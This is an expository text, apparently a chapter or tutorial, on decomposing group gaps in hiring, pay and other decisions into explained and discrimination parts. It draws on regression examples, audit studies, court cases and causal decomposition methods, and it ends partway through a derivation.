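First, suppose pay depends exactly on true skill and group, but the file records skill with a reliability of 0.8. Direct regression gives $2, which is the true $1 plus $1 from measurement error. Reverse regression compares people with the same pay. Among them, those from A have one point less true skill and, because the noise averages zero, one point less recorded skill on average, so reverse regression correctly gives $1.

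Now suppose the file records skill accurately, but the employer also pays for something it sees in interviews that is unrelated to group or recorded skill. Recorded skill accounts for 80% of the variance of pay within each group. Direct regression is now correct, because people with the same recorded skill have equally good interviews on average in both groups. Reverse regression is wrong, because a person from B with high pay probably had a good interview, while a person from A with the same pay is closer to A's average. Within each group, recorded skill rises by 0.8 points per dollar of pay, so at equal pay A's members have 5 − 0.8 × 6 = 0.2 points more recorded skill. The estimate is therefore 0.2 / 0.8 = $0.25 of discrimination against A.

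| What the file records | True premium for A | Direct regression | Reverse regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with noise, and pay depends only on skill and group | $1 | $2 | $1 |
| Skill exactly, but not interviews that also affect pay | $1 | $1 | −$0.25 |

Goldberger showed, contrary to advocates of reverse regression, that direct regression doesn't necessarily exaggerate discrimination when employers know more about workers than analysts do. The employers' extra information biases the direct estimate only if it differs between the groups among people with the same recorded qualifications. The formula for a missing feature implies the same condition.

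If other influences also affect pay and the record of qualifications is noisy, direct regression overestimates the premium and reverse regression underestimates it, so the true premium lies between the two estimates. This holds only for a single qualification. In one of Goldberger's examples with two qualifications, the true premium is 1, but direct regression gives 2.33 and reverse regression gives 1.27.

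When workers are compared on several qualifications, Goldberger found only one model that justifies reverse regression. Each qualification must be a separate noisy indicator of the employer's assessment, and that assessment and group must fully determine pay. An analyst can test the model by checking whether each qualification used alone gives the same estimate, apart from sampling error. The model clearly failed this test for both sex and race in data from a national survey. It passed in data from a Chicago bank, but those data included only 37 women. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied Goldberger's approach to faculty salaries at a large university and got 11 estimates that were inconsistent with one another.

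Passing the test isn't sufficient either. If random variation also affects pay, all the estimates still agree, but all of them are too low.

### Who is in the file

Wage data cover only people with jobs. If getting a job depends on something the file omits, employees from A and B may differ even when they have the same recorded features.

Suppose groups A and B each have 50 strong and 50 weak applicants, and the payroll file doesn't show which is which. Employers hire everyone from A, paying strong workers $30 an hour and weak ones $20. They hire only the strong applicants from B and pay them $25. The average wage is $25 in both groups, so there is no gap to split, even though employers reject B's weak applicants and pay its strong ones $5 an hour less than A's.

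Selection can also create a mapping part when pay is fair. Suppose employers offer $30 to every strong applicant and $20 to every weak one, but the weak applicants in group A have other income and decline. Employees from A then average $30 and those from B average $25. The $5 gap is entirely in the mapping part, although people with the same ability get the same pay.

Police records have the same problem because they cover only people whom officers stopped. If officers stop B's members on weaker grounds, the records include more people from B who pose no threat. Officers could then use force equally often on stopped people from both groups, even if they use it more often on B's members than on A's members who behave the same way.

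Neal and Johnson tried to include people without jobs. About 91% of Black men and 97.5% of white men in their sample had worked. They assumed that anyone without work could have earned less than the median for men with similar test scores, so assigning nonworkers any very low wage would not change the median. After adjusting for test scores, the gap in median log wages was −0.134, nearly twice the −0.072 gap in average wages among workers. They regard 0.134 as an upper limit on the size of the gap in average wage offers, because a correction that large would require nonworkers' offers to average only a tenth of workers' wages.

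Economists also use statistical models of who works to correct the wage equations, and they must then decide how to count the correction when they split the gap. Oaxaca gives an example from a study of Israeli salaried professionals with a gap of 0.26 in log wages. Keeping the correction separate gave a discrimination estimate of 0.17, or 65% of the gap. Dividing it between the explained and discriminatory parts lowered the estimate to 0.10, or 38%, with the same data.

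### How much would a missing feature have to explain?

Critics can always suggest another missing feature. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a feature would have to be to change the conclusion. In the running example, a licence that raises hiring rates by 40 percentage points would have to be 40 percentage points more common in A, among equally qualified applicants, to account for all 16 unexplained points. Qualification accounts for 8 points when A's mapping is the reference, so the missing feature would have to contribute twice as much, beyond any effect it has through its connection with qualification.

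That comparison makes a claim about missing features easier to judge, but it can't rule one out, because the file may omit what the employer cares about most.

For noisy measures, an analyst can calculate bounds from a range of plausible reliabilities. Suppose a $7 gap splits into a $4 features part and a $3 mapping part, and the reliability is between 0.7 and 0.9. The true features part is then between $4/0.9 = $4.44 and $4/0.7 = $5.71, which leaves between $1.29 and $2.56 for the mapping part. These bounds are valid only if noise is the only problem.

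### Experiments that fix the features

Researchers can avoid missing features by inventing the applicants. In a résumé audit, they send employers fictitious applications and assign the group at random, usually through the name. The employer knows only what the researchers wrote, so the applicants have no unrecorded differences. Random assignment gives the features the same distribution in both groups, so apart from chance, the whole gap in responses is the mapping part.

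In the lecture notes *Discrimination*, Williams (2015) describes the best-known example. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent more than 5,000 résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. The callback rate was 9.65% for résumés with white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, about 50% higher than the 6.45% rate for those with names such as Lakisha Washington.

Some audits send pairs of trained actors to interviews instead. Heckman and Siegelman criticized these audits in 1992 because the researchers may not match the pairs well enough, and because the actors know the purpose of the study and may unconsciously behave in ways that produce evidence of discrimination. These audits also often have small samples. Studies that send résumés avoid most of these problems, but they measure only the first stage of hiring.

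An audit is much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than an unexplained gap in survey data, but it doesn't show whether the cause is dislike or statistical discrimination. We also can't convert a gap in callbacks into a share of the national wage gap, because the wage gap also depends on where people apply, what they accept, and how employers pay and promote them.

### Unequal formulas and their causes

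Oaxaca warns that even with complete and accurate data, the mapping part wouldn't necessarily measure the employer prejudice in Becker's theory. It could also reflect statistical discrimination or monopsony power, an employer's ability to pay less because its workers can't easily leave. If women are less likely than men to quit over low pay, perhaps because they need to work near home, a firm can profit by paying them less. Ransom and Oaxaca studied an American company that had lost a sex discrimination case. They predicted a wage gap from men's and women's different responses to pay, and it was very close to the estimated gap.

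Men and women might also have different wage equations in a market without discrimination. One reason is that a year of experience can involve different amounts of training. Someone who expects a shorter career has less reason to invest in training, so their pay may rise more slowly with experience even if employers reward training equally. But women may also get less training because employers refuse to provide it. Oaxaca sees no simple way to tell how much of the difference in training is voluntary.

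Annual earnings raise a similar problem, since women may work fewer hours by choice or because employers offer them fewer hours. He concludes that what society calls discrimination is "decided by a complex cultural and political process".

### Incomplete regressions in court

Courts have to decide cases without a complete list of features, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered how to treat an incomplete one in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). Until 1965, North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service had separate white and Black branches and paid Black employees less. Regressions using education, tenure and job title showed that Black employees still earned $331 a year less than comparable white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. A lower court rejected the regressions because they did not include every measurable variable thought to affect salaries.

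The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Leaving out variables will normally "affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility", although some regressions may be too incomplete to be relevant. Employees need only show that discrimination is more likely than not, and a court must consider a regression together with the other evidence.

The Court's treatment of the missing variables closely follows the logic of the error formula. The employer blamed differences in how much each county contributed to salaries. But the government had evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed little, and without such a concentration, county differences could hardly explain the racial gap. Another missing variable was job performance. When the employer's own expert added performance rankings, the estimated gap rose from $384 to $475. (A fifth of the data was missing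 from that second regression, so the rise may not be due to performance.)

The Court also criticized the employer for asserting that many factors affect pay without trying to show that they would remove the gap. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, turned this criticism into a rule that an employer challenging a regression must show that the factors it says are missing would weaken the evidence of a disparity. The rule is sensible for deciding cases, because the employer usually has the records, but it doesn't make an incomplete regression more accurate.

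### The EU's 5% threshold

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 also makes the employer responsible for explaining the gap. Employers with at least 100 workers must report pay differences between women and men within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. If average pay in a category differs by 5% or more, the employer must either justify the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria or correct it within six months. Otherwise, it must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives.

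The directive therefore treats a 5% gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. In small categories, many such gaps will arise by chance. Suppose a category has ten women and ten men, and pay is unrelated to sex but has a standard deviation of 15% of the average. The difference between women's and men's average pay then has a standard error of 6.7%, so a gap of at least 5% in either direction will appear almost half the time. A gap below 5% doesn't show equal treatment either, since differences in relevant features could hide unequal pay.

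If the employer can't justify the gap, it has to decide whose pay to raise. The simplest solution is to give every woman a raise equal to the average shortfall, but Oaxaca objects that this ignores how underpaid each woman is and bases raises on sex instead of individual merit.

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law. On 18 September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported that only five of the 27 had fully done so: Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted some of the rules, and 13 other countries were preparing bills or had sent them to parliament.

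## Does a fully explained gap rule discrimination out?

Suppose that, at every level of the recorded features, an employer hires from both groups at the same rate. The two outcome mappings are then identical, so the mapping part is zero whichever reference we use, and the features "explain" the whole gap. An employer accused of discrimination could cite this as evidence that it treats people with the same features alike. But discrimination can also affect which features people have, or which features the employer rewards.

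In the running example, 60% of A's applicants and 40% of B's are highly qualified. Suppose the groups were equally able when they left school, but colleges turned away many able students from B. If the employer hires every highly qualified applicant and nobody else, the hiring gap is 20 points, all of it in the features part. The colleges' discrimination caused the entire gap, but splitting the employer's decisions can't reveal this because the split takes everyone's qualifications as given.

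### A requirement that serves no purpose

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the company applied its diploma requirement to everyone, although diplomas had no significant relation to job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn the case into a small model in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Half of the employees are Black, and half have a diploma. Experience, E, is spread evenly from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving, and is unrelated to race or diplomas. The company never promotes employees without a diploma and promotes the others with probability E.

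Let ρ be the correlation between being Black and having a diploma. Then (1 + ρ)/2 of Black employees and (1 − ρ)/2 of white employees have one. Average experience is ½, so the promotion rates are (1 + ρ)/4 and (1 − ρ)/4, and the gap between them is −ρ/2. With ρ = −0.4, the figures are:

| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Have a diploma | 70% | 30% |
| Promotion rate with a diploma | 50% | 50% |
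| Promotion rate without one | 0% | 0% |
| **Overall promotion rate** | **35%** | **15%** |

If the features are diploma and experience, the features part is 0.5 × (70 − 30) = 20 points. The mapping part is zero, because two people with the same diploma status and experience always have the same chance of promotion. If experience is the only feature, the features part is zero because both groups have the same experience, so the mapping part is 20 points.

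Adding one column to the file therefore turns a wholly unexplained gap into a wholly explained one, although the company's decisions are the same. The company made the diploma a condition of promotion, which is the only reason it predicts promotions so well and would look like an excellent feature to include. To learn whether the diploma is a good reason to promote someone, we would need evidence about job performance, which promotion records don't contain.

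### Job rank

Sometimes the decision-maker also controls the feature. Suppose a company pays managers $40 an hour and everyone else $25. If 60% of its employees in A and 20% of those in B are managers, average pay is $34 in A and $28 in B. Job rank explains the whole $6 gap. But if the company promotes people from A more readily than equally able people from B, it is discriminating in promotions, even though it pays both groups equally within each rank.

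The staff badge in the running example is an extreme case. The employer gives it to every new recruit and no one else, so it explains the whole hiring gap because having a badge is equivalent to having been hired.

The regressions in *Bazemore v. Friday* controlled for job title, so the racial pay gaps they estimated left out any pay that Black employees lost because their employer gave them lower titles.

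Leaving rank out can also mislead. Managers may have skills that the file doesn't record, and without rank the analyst would count the reward for those skills as unexplained. A better approach is to treat promotion as a separate outcome and split the gap in promotion rates too. A split of pay within ranks then answers the narrower question of whether the company pays people in the same job equally.

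### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example of an explained gap comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For the fall of 1973, its graduate programmes admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell examined the figures in *Science* in 1975. Because each of the 101 departments and interdepartmental programmes chose its own students, the three researchers compared men and women who had applied to the same department or programme.

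Few departments admitted significantly more or fewer women than expected, and about as many seemed to favour women as men. When the researchers pooled the departments' results, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were harder for anyone to get into. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

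The six largest departments show how this works:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| **All six** | **44.5%** | **30.3%** | **2,691** | **1,835** |

If these departments had admitted women at the men's rates, 30.3% of the women would still have been admitted. So with the men's mapping as the reference, the features part accounts for the entire 14.2-point gap, and the mapping part is almost exactly zero. With the women's mapping, the features part is about 21 points and the mapping part is −7. About 6 of those 7 points come from department A, which received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's.

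Conditioning on department is reasonable if the question is whether admissions committees preferred men to women. The figures give little sign of such a preference, but they don't show why women applied to the departments they did. Bickel and his co-authors concluded that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Some departments may also have put women off through their advertising or a reputation for treating women badly. The university would then have helped to cause the difference in applications that explains its admissions gap.

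The data also contain no measure of how good the applicants were. If only exceptionally strong women applied to some male-dominated departments, equal admission rates there would suggest discrimination against them. For the same reason, the 82% in department A could reflect favouritism or better applicants.

### Total, direct and systemic discrimination

Economists call features such as department and job rank "bad controls" because discrimination may have affected them. Including one can hide discrimination, but omitting it can make legitimate differences look like discrimination. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) make this choice explicit by having the researcher first define what makes two people equally qualified. Total discrimination is then any average difference in how a decision-maker treats equally qualified people from different groups.

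Let Q be the chosen measure of qualification, and let the features X be everything the employer sees apart from group. Total discrimination at qualification level q is

E[Y | Q = q, G = A] − E[Y | Q = q, G = B]

Since the employer learns about Q only through X, the law of total expectation lets us replace each term with an average of that group's outcome mapping. Adding and subtracting what B's members would get under A's mapping then gives

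systemic part = E[m_A(X) | Q = q, G = A] − E[m_A(X) | Q = q, G = B]
direct part = E[m_A(X) − m_B(X) | Q = q, G = B]

These are the features part and the mapping part, but calculated among equally qualified people. The direct part is different treatment of people who look the same to the employer. The systemic part arises because decisions made elsewhere make equally qualified people from A and B look different to the employer. As before, we could use B's mapping as the reference instead, or average the two versions.

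In the running example, the size of the systemic part depends heavily on Q. Assume that the employer sees only group and qualification level, and use A's mapping as the reference. If Q is the qualification level itself, equally qualified people have the same features, so there is no systemic part. If we instead assume that everyone starts out equal and count every later difference as systemic, the whole features part becomes discrimination. School grades could be an intermediate choice. Suppose that colleges prefer A's members, which makes them 10 percentage points more likely to become highly qualified than others with the same grades. The systemic part is then 0.10 × 40 = 4 points.

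| Measure of qualification | Direct | Systemic | Total discrimination | Rest of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded qualification level | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| School grades | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| None (everyone starts equal) | 16 | 8 | 24 | 0 |

Changing the measure can even reverse the conclusion. In a 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who all measure correctly but answer different questions about whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often to Black and white patients. The first gives doctors otherwise identical files for Black and white patients and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often to the white patients. The second compares patients who tell a nurse the same medical history and finds that white patients get slightly more recommendations, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. The doctors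 partly correct for this, which is why the first economist found a difference in the other direction. The third compares patients who have the same underlying cancer status and finds that doctors recommend screening much more often to the white patients, since Black patients often know less about their relatives' illnesses.

The draft also separates two sources of the systemic part, informational and technological. When the source is informational, equally productive people have different evidence of their productivity, as with the nurses' notes. When it is technological, earlier discrimination has changed productivity itself, for example by denying people training. An employer can correct for misleading evidence without hiring less productive workers, but can't restore missing skills by reading an application differently.

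It is harder to decide how to treat people's own choices, such as taking a flexible job or not asking for a raise. Differences in these choices due to socialization count as systemic discrimination only if the researcher includes the choices in the system under study. Bohren and colleagues describe whether to include them as an open debate, and their formula doesn't determine the answer.

### Two iterated audits

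An ordinary résumé audit holds the features fixed, so it measures only direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues designed the iterated audit to measure systemic discrimination as well. It needs evidence of how much decision-makers discriminate at each stage and how the result of one stage affects the next. Researchers can estimate these separately and combine the estimates. Where the features are too complex for that, they can create applications that already contain the effects of earlier discrimination and see how employers respond.

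The researchers' first experiment used separate estimates. According to the 2024 draft, they sent fictitious résumés to car-industry firms that an earlier audit had found to discriminate heavily. The résumés had distinctively white or Black names, and some listed one previous job.

| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
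| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

An audit of experienced applicants alone would find a modest gap of 4 points. But Black applicants have more trouble getting a first job that would give them experience. To estimate how much more, the researchers counted local job openings and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers' answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it.

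A simplified calculation shows why the number of openings matters. Suppose everyone applies for every local opening and each application has an independent chance of success. For applicants without experience, that chance is about 14% if they are white and 7% if they are Black. After one application, the gap between the shares of white and Black applicants who have found a job is 7 percentage points. After eight, the median number of openings, the gap is 25 points. After 50, it is only about 2 points, because nearly everyone has found a job.

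At the median number of openings, Bohren and colleagues found that nearly half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic. This share depends on the reference mapping. In the callback rates above, experience adds 13.8 points for Black applicants but only 5.4 for white applicants, so the systemic part in callbacks is about two and a half times as large with the mapping for Black applicants as with the one for white applicants. The evidence that experience narrows the racial gap is also not very strong. In the regression with city controls, experience narrows the gap by an estimated 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.4.

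In the second experiment, 296 hiring managers rated candidates for science and engineering jobs based on résumés and recommendation letters. A large language model wrote the letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The candidates came in three versions: a man with a letter written for a man, a woman with the same letter but with a female name and pronouns, and a woman with a letter written for a woman.

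The gap between the first and third versions measures total discrimination. Women with women's letters scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on the likelihood of being hired and 0.31 lower on expected wages. When women had the men's letters, the gaps were small and statistically insignificant, and the wage difference slightly favoured women. Switching from the men's letters to the women's lowered women's ratings by 0.27 standard deviations for hiring and 0.43 for wages. Almost all the discrimination therefore came from the letters.

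This could help explain why recent audits with identical applications find little discrimination against women. But a language model wrote these letters, so although earlier research had found similar differences in human letters, the experiment doesn't show how much real referees' wording disadvantages women. It also doesn't show what the managers were reacting to. When Bohren and colleagues controlled for how strongly each letter stressed ability, leadership and independence, the total gap hardly changed.

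### Included-variable bias

Many analysts try to avoid leaving features out by controlling for everything in the file, which statisticians call a "kitchen sink" regression. Jung and colleagues warn that this can cause included-variable bias, in which irrelevant features explain away a disparity that they don't justify. The diploma is such a feature in their model of *Griggs*. Deciding which features to drop is hard in practice, since nearly every feature predicts performance at least slightly.

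*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes a solution called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all the available features to predict what would justify the decision. For a police officer deciding whether to frisk someone, this is the chance that the person has a weapon. The analyst then compares frisk rates between groups among people with the same predicted risk, so each feature counts only to the extent that it predicts weapons. Finally, the analyst tests how far errors in the predictions could change the result.

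The data cover 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. In the raw data, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. With every recorded feature in the regression, this ratio fell to about 1.2. But an estimated 2.7% of the white people stopped carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people, so a difference in average risk can't explain why officers frisked Black people more.

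A simulation of ten million stops shows how large the bias can be. The chance of a frisk depended on the circumstances of the stop and never directly on race, and the kitchen-sink regression correctly found almost no difference in treatment. Yet among people with the same risk, the disparity ratio was 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, where 1 would mean no disparity. The simulated officers were responding to circumstances that were more common in stops of minority pedestrians but poorly predicted who had a weapon.

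Risk adjustment requires a clear and measurable goal. Finding weapons is one, but being "a good colleague" is much harder to record. The police learn whether someone has a weapon only if they frisk them, so the analyst has to assume that, among people with the same recorded features, those who were frisked and those who weren't carried weapons equally often. But officers may have noticed something they didn't write down. Jung and colleagues therefore let the predictions be wrong by a chosen average amount and calculate the largest and smallest disparities that would still fit the data.

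The method can also miss direct discrimination. If the risk predictions use race, an officer who frisks everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk will show no disparity at equal risk. But that officer may frisk a Black pedestrian and let a white one go in otherwise identical circumstances, because the groups' averages differ. A kitchen-sink regression could detect this, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

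### Exempting some features

Another approach is to list the features that may legitimately produce a disparity. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) calls these features exempt and splits the total disparity into an exempt and a non-exempt part. In the *Griggs* model, all 20 points are non-exempt if only experience is exempt, and none are if the diploma is exempt too. The list of exemptions has the same role as the measure of qualification, and someone has to justify it on grounds other than the data.

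*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* further divides each part into a statistically visible component and a masked one. The employer who applied different standards to A and B but hired 40% of each is an example of masking. The differences in treatment cancel out, so group and hiring are unrelated overall.

The paper's main theoretical result is that no measure based only on observed data can have all the properties it lists as desirable. The preferred measure is counterfactual, so it depends on assumptions about causes. Such measures are often hard to calculate, so the paper also gives several approximations based on observed data, each of which lacks some of the properties.

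### Responsibility for an inherited gap

A serious objection to treating a features part as evidence of discrimination is that an employer who ignores group and rewards only relevant skills will still have one whenever the groups' skills differ. A skill gap that existed before people applied is therefore no evidence against the employer, whatever caused it.

Blaming the last decision may also lead to the wrong remedy. In the example of the colleges that turned away students from B, the employer could equalize hiring rates by using a lower standard for B. But that would directly discriminate against better-qualified applicants from A, and B's members would still lack the education the colleges had denied them. Changing the colleges' admissions would remove the cause. Neal and Johnson concluded that most of the US racial wage gap comes from obstacles to acquiring skills in childhood, which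 similarly directs attention to schools and families more than to employers.

Bohren and colleagues' results partly support this objection. The researchers suggest intervening in entry-level hiring, where the first audit found the most direct discrimination, to reduce disparities in later rounds. By their definition, an employer's decisions can show systemic discrimination even if that employer has done nothing wrong, so the label is easy to misread as an accusation.

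But the objection doesn't apply to an employer who created the feature or chose to reward it without good reason. A company that promotes unfairly is responsible for its employees' ranks. Duke Power didn't cause the racial difference in schooling, but it chose to require a diploma that the jobs didn't need. Similarly, US disparate-impact law doesn't excuse a requirement that the employer can't justify, even if the employer didn't cause the group difference.

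Recommendation letters fall in between. The hiring manager didn't write them but could give less weight to their wording. In a 2022 working paper, Bohren and colleagues tested whether people make such corrections. Participants predicted how well workers had done a task, using a score that was biased against a randomly chosen group. They knew about the bias and earned more for accurate predictions, but corrected for only part of it. A second set of participants saw those predictions instead of the scores and made no significant correction for the bias that remained. Telling decision-makers that their evidence is biased may therefore do less than improving the evidence.

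## What must be assumed to read the two parts as causes?

*Factors contributing to racial disparities in influenza vaccinations* splits the gap in flu vaccination between Black and white people and finds that the features part makes up 29% of it. It concludes that the gap could shrink by 29% if the two populations had the same average features. The split alone doesn't support this prediction, because it shows how often people with certain features get vaccinated, not how often people would get vaccinated if their features changed.

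The same problem arises for the employer with 1,000 applicants. With B's mapping as the reference, the features part is 10 points, because B's hiring rate would rise from 30% to 40% if B had A's qualifications and the rate at each level stayed the same. Reading this as the effect of training assumes that newly qualified applicants would be hired as often as those who are highly qualified now. That assumption would fail if the employer cared only about the interview, and motivated people tended both to gain qualifications and to impress interviewers. Training the less qualified applicants would then not get any of them hired.

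*Decomposing mental health inequities* points out that the Oaxaca-Blinder method does not assume any causal order among group, features and outcome, so a causal conclusion needs additional assumptions.

### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under a specified condition. Let T be 1 for people who receive some treatment and 0 for the rest. Here the treatment is being highly qualified. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y¹ with high qualifications and Y⁰ without them, and the difference between the two, δ = Y¹ − Y⁰, is the effect on that applicant. The outcome that actually occurs is

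Y = Y⁰ + Tδ

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same person. In the table below, the hiring rates in ordinary type come from the employer's file, and those in italics are invented.

| Applicants | Hiring rate with high qualifications | Hiring rate without | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 70% | *40%* | 30 |
| A, low | *50%* | 30% | 20 |
| B, high | 60% | *20%* | 40 |
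| B, low | *30%* | 10% | 20 |

In the file, B's highly qualified applicants have a hiring rate 50 points above the others', but the average effect of qualifications across the group is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28 points. The 50-point difference overstates the average effect because B's highly qualified applicants would be hired more often than the others even without their qualifications, and because qualifications raise their hiring rate more.

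There is also more than one way to make 60% of B's applicants highly qualified:

| Change | B's hiring rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A random 100 of the 300 less qualified applicants get training | 34% |
| A lottery decides which 60% of all B's applicants are highly qualified | 30.8% |
| Calculation behind the features part | 40% |

The training gets 20 more people hired. The lottery gets only 4 more hired, because it takes qualifications from 80 people, who each lose 40 percentage points in their chance of being hired, and gives them to 180 people, who each gain 20 points. Neither change comes close to the 40% that the features part might suggest.

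To estimate effects from a file that lacks the italic figures, we need three assumptions. The first is that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This fails if the employer has a fixed number of vacancies, because a newly qualified applicant then takes a job from someone else. The second is overlap, which here means that some people of every relevant kind got the treatment and some didn't.

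The assumption that causes the most trouble is that there is no unrecorded confounding. A confounder is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, as motivation did above. If C is the list of recorded confounders, the assumption for Y¹ is

E[Y¹ | T = 1, C, G] = E[Y¹ | T = 0, C, G]

In words, among people of the same group with the same C, those who got the treatment show what the others would have got with it. The law of total expectation then turns a quantity nobody can observe into one we can estimate:

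E[Y¹ | G = g] = E[ E[Y | T = 1, C, G = g] | G = g ]

These assumptions let us predict how the gap would change if a feature changed, without deciding whether group membership is itself a cause. To ask what would have happened to someone in B had they been in A, we also need potential outcomes for group membership, which requires much stronger assumptions.

### Equalizing childhoods or test scores

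Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) address the narrower question in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*. They return to the dispute over test scores and the racial wage gap, using later wages from the survey that Neal and Johnson used. Black men's log wages in 2006 were on average 0.41 below white men's, and controlling for the test score reduced the difference to 0.13. But childhood circumstances affect both test scores and wages, so part of this reduction might be due to those circumstances.

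The study compares four hypothetical interventions. Each gives Black men a random draw from white men's distribution of test scores, childhood circumstances (mother's education, family income and poverty), or both.

| What the intervention equalizes | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores among men with similar childhoods | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
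| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores only | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |

The second row uses the usual method of mediation analysis, which traces an effect through an intermediate variable. It starts from a smaller gap because it compares only men with similar childhoods. Jackson and VanderWeele object that this approach would give poor Black children the test scores of poor white children, which are already low, and leave the gap between richer and poorer childhoods in place.

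Their own proposal is the last row. In a linear model, the gap that remains is

race coefficient + childhood coefficient × difference in average childhood circumstances

Both coefficients come from a regression that includes test scores. The test-score term disappears because the intervention makes the average scores equal. Of the 0.14 that remains, 0.11 is the race coefficient and about 0.03 reflects the ways childhood circumstances affect wages other than through test scores.

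The calculation assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both scores and wages among men of the same race and age with similar childhoods. Jackson and VanderWeele acknowledge that their data omit parts of childhood such as parents' occupations. The 0.14 also has a standard error of 0.10, so the true remaining gap could be close to zero or much larger. Schools also can't assign test scores directly. When Jackson and VanderWeele equalized years of schooling instead of test scores, the wage gap fell by only 27%, so the prediction depends heavily on what education would change.

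They also show that for an Oaxaca-Blinder split to give the same answers, the analyst must adjust for every confounder of the features that the intervention changes. Neither race nor an earlier feature in the analysis may affect the confounders of a later one. For example, if childhood poverty leads to a worse school, and the school affects both test scores and wages, the ordinary method fails and a more general formula is needed.

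### Closing a gap by a stated rule

*The Gap-Closing Estimand* (Lundberg, 2024) starts with a rule for assigning a treatment, such as access to college. Its estimand, the quantity to be estimated, is the gap that would remain if an intervention equalized the treatment under that rule. The rule might give everyone the treatment, give it to nobody, or give each person the same chance of it.

In the hiring example, the gap would be 20 points if everyone were highly qualified, 22 if nobody were, and 21 if every applicant had a 50% chance of being highly qualified. Equalizing qualifications would therefore close only 2 to 4 points of the 24-point gap, even though the features part is 8 or 10 points, depending on the reference mapping.

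The method needs the same assumptions about the treatment as above and none about the causal effect of group. Lundberg (2025) discusses an important limit of the method in *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity*, a study of how occupational segregation contributes to a racial health gap. Most studies of segregation examine what would happen if particular people held different positions in existing society. They don't show what society would be like without segregation, when the occupations themselves might have different pay and conditions.

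Such results can depend heavily on which feature the researchers choose to equalize. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewers give each grant proposal a preliminary score, and a panel then discusses roughly half of the proposals. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, analysed proposals from 2014 to 2016, when panels discussed about 56% of those from white applicants and 44% of those from Black applicants. They estimated that equalizing the preliminary scores would shrink the gap from 12.3 percentage points to 0.1, while equalizing career stage, degree, the institution's funding or the scientific field would barely change it.

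Panel time is limited, so a better score for one proposal can keep another from being discussed. Prakash and colleagues therefore held the share of proposals discussed in each review group at its actual level, which few decompositions do.

The scores largely determine which proposals the panel discusses, so the result for the scores is not very surprising. That result doesn't explain why Black applicants got worse scores, so Prakash and colleagues recommend looking for interventions earlier in the process. The NIH has since replaced reviewers' numerical ratings of applicants and their institutions with a single yes-or-no judgement, partly to reduce the influence of reputation. Simulations by Prakash and colleagues suggest that this change will hardly affect the gap if reviewers' standards match past discussion rates.

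### Who gets the treatment and who gains from it

A treatment can widen a gap even if it is equally common in both groups and equally effective on average. Suppose half of each group goes to college, but in group A the people who benefit most go, while in group B a lottery decides who goes. College then raises the average outcome more in A than in B. Yu and Elwert (2024) account for this possibility in their split in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*.

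The derivation starts from Y = Y⁰ + Tδ. Averaging within a group gives

E[Y | g] = E[Y⁰ | g] + E[Tδ | g]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

E[Y | g] = E[Y⁰ | g] + E[T | g] · E[δ | g] + Cov(T, δ | g)

The covariance is positive when people who gain more from the treatment are more likely to get it. Since T has two values, the covariance equals the variance of T times the difference in average effect between treated and untreated people. In the hiring example, the covariance is 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.024 in A and 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.048 in B.

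Now subtract B's equation from A's, and split the difference between the two products in the same way as a gap:

gap = E[Y⁰ | A] − E[Y⁰ | B]
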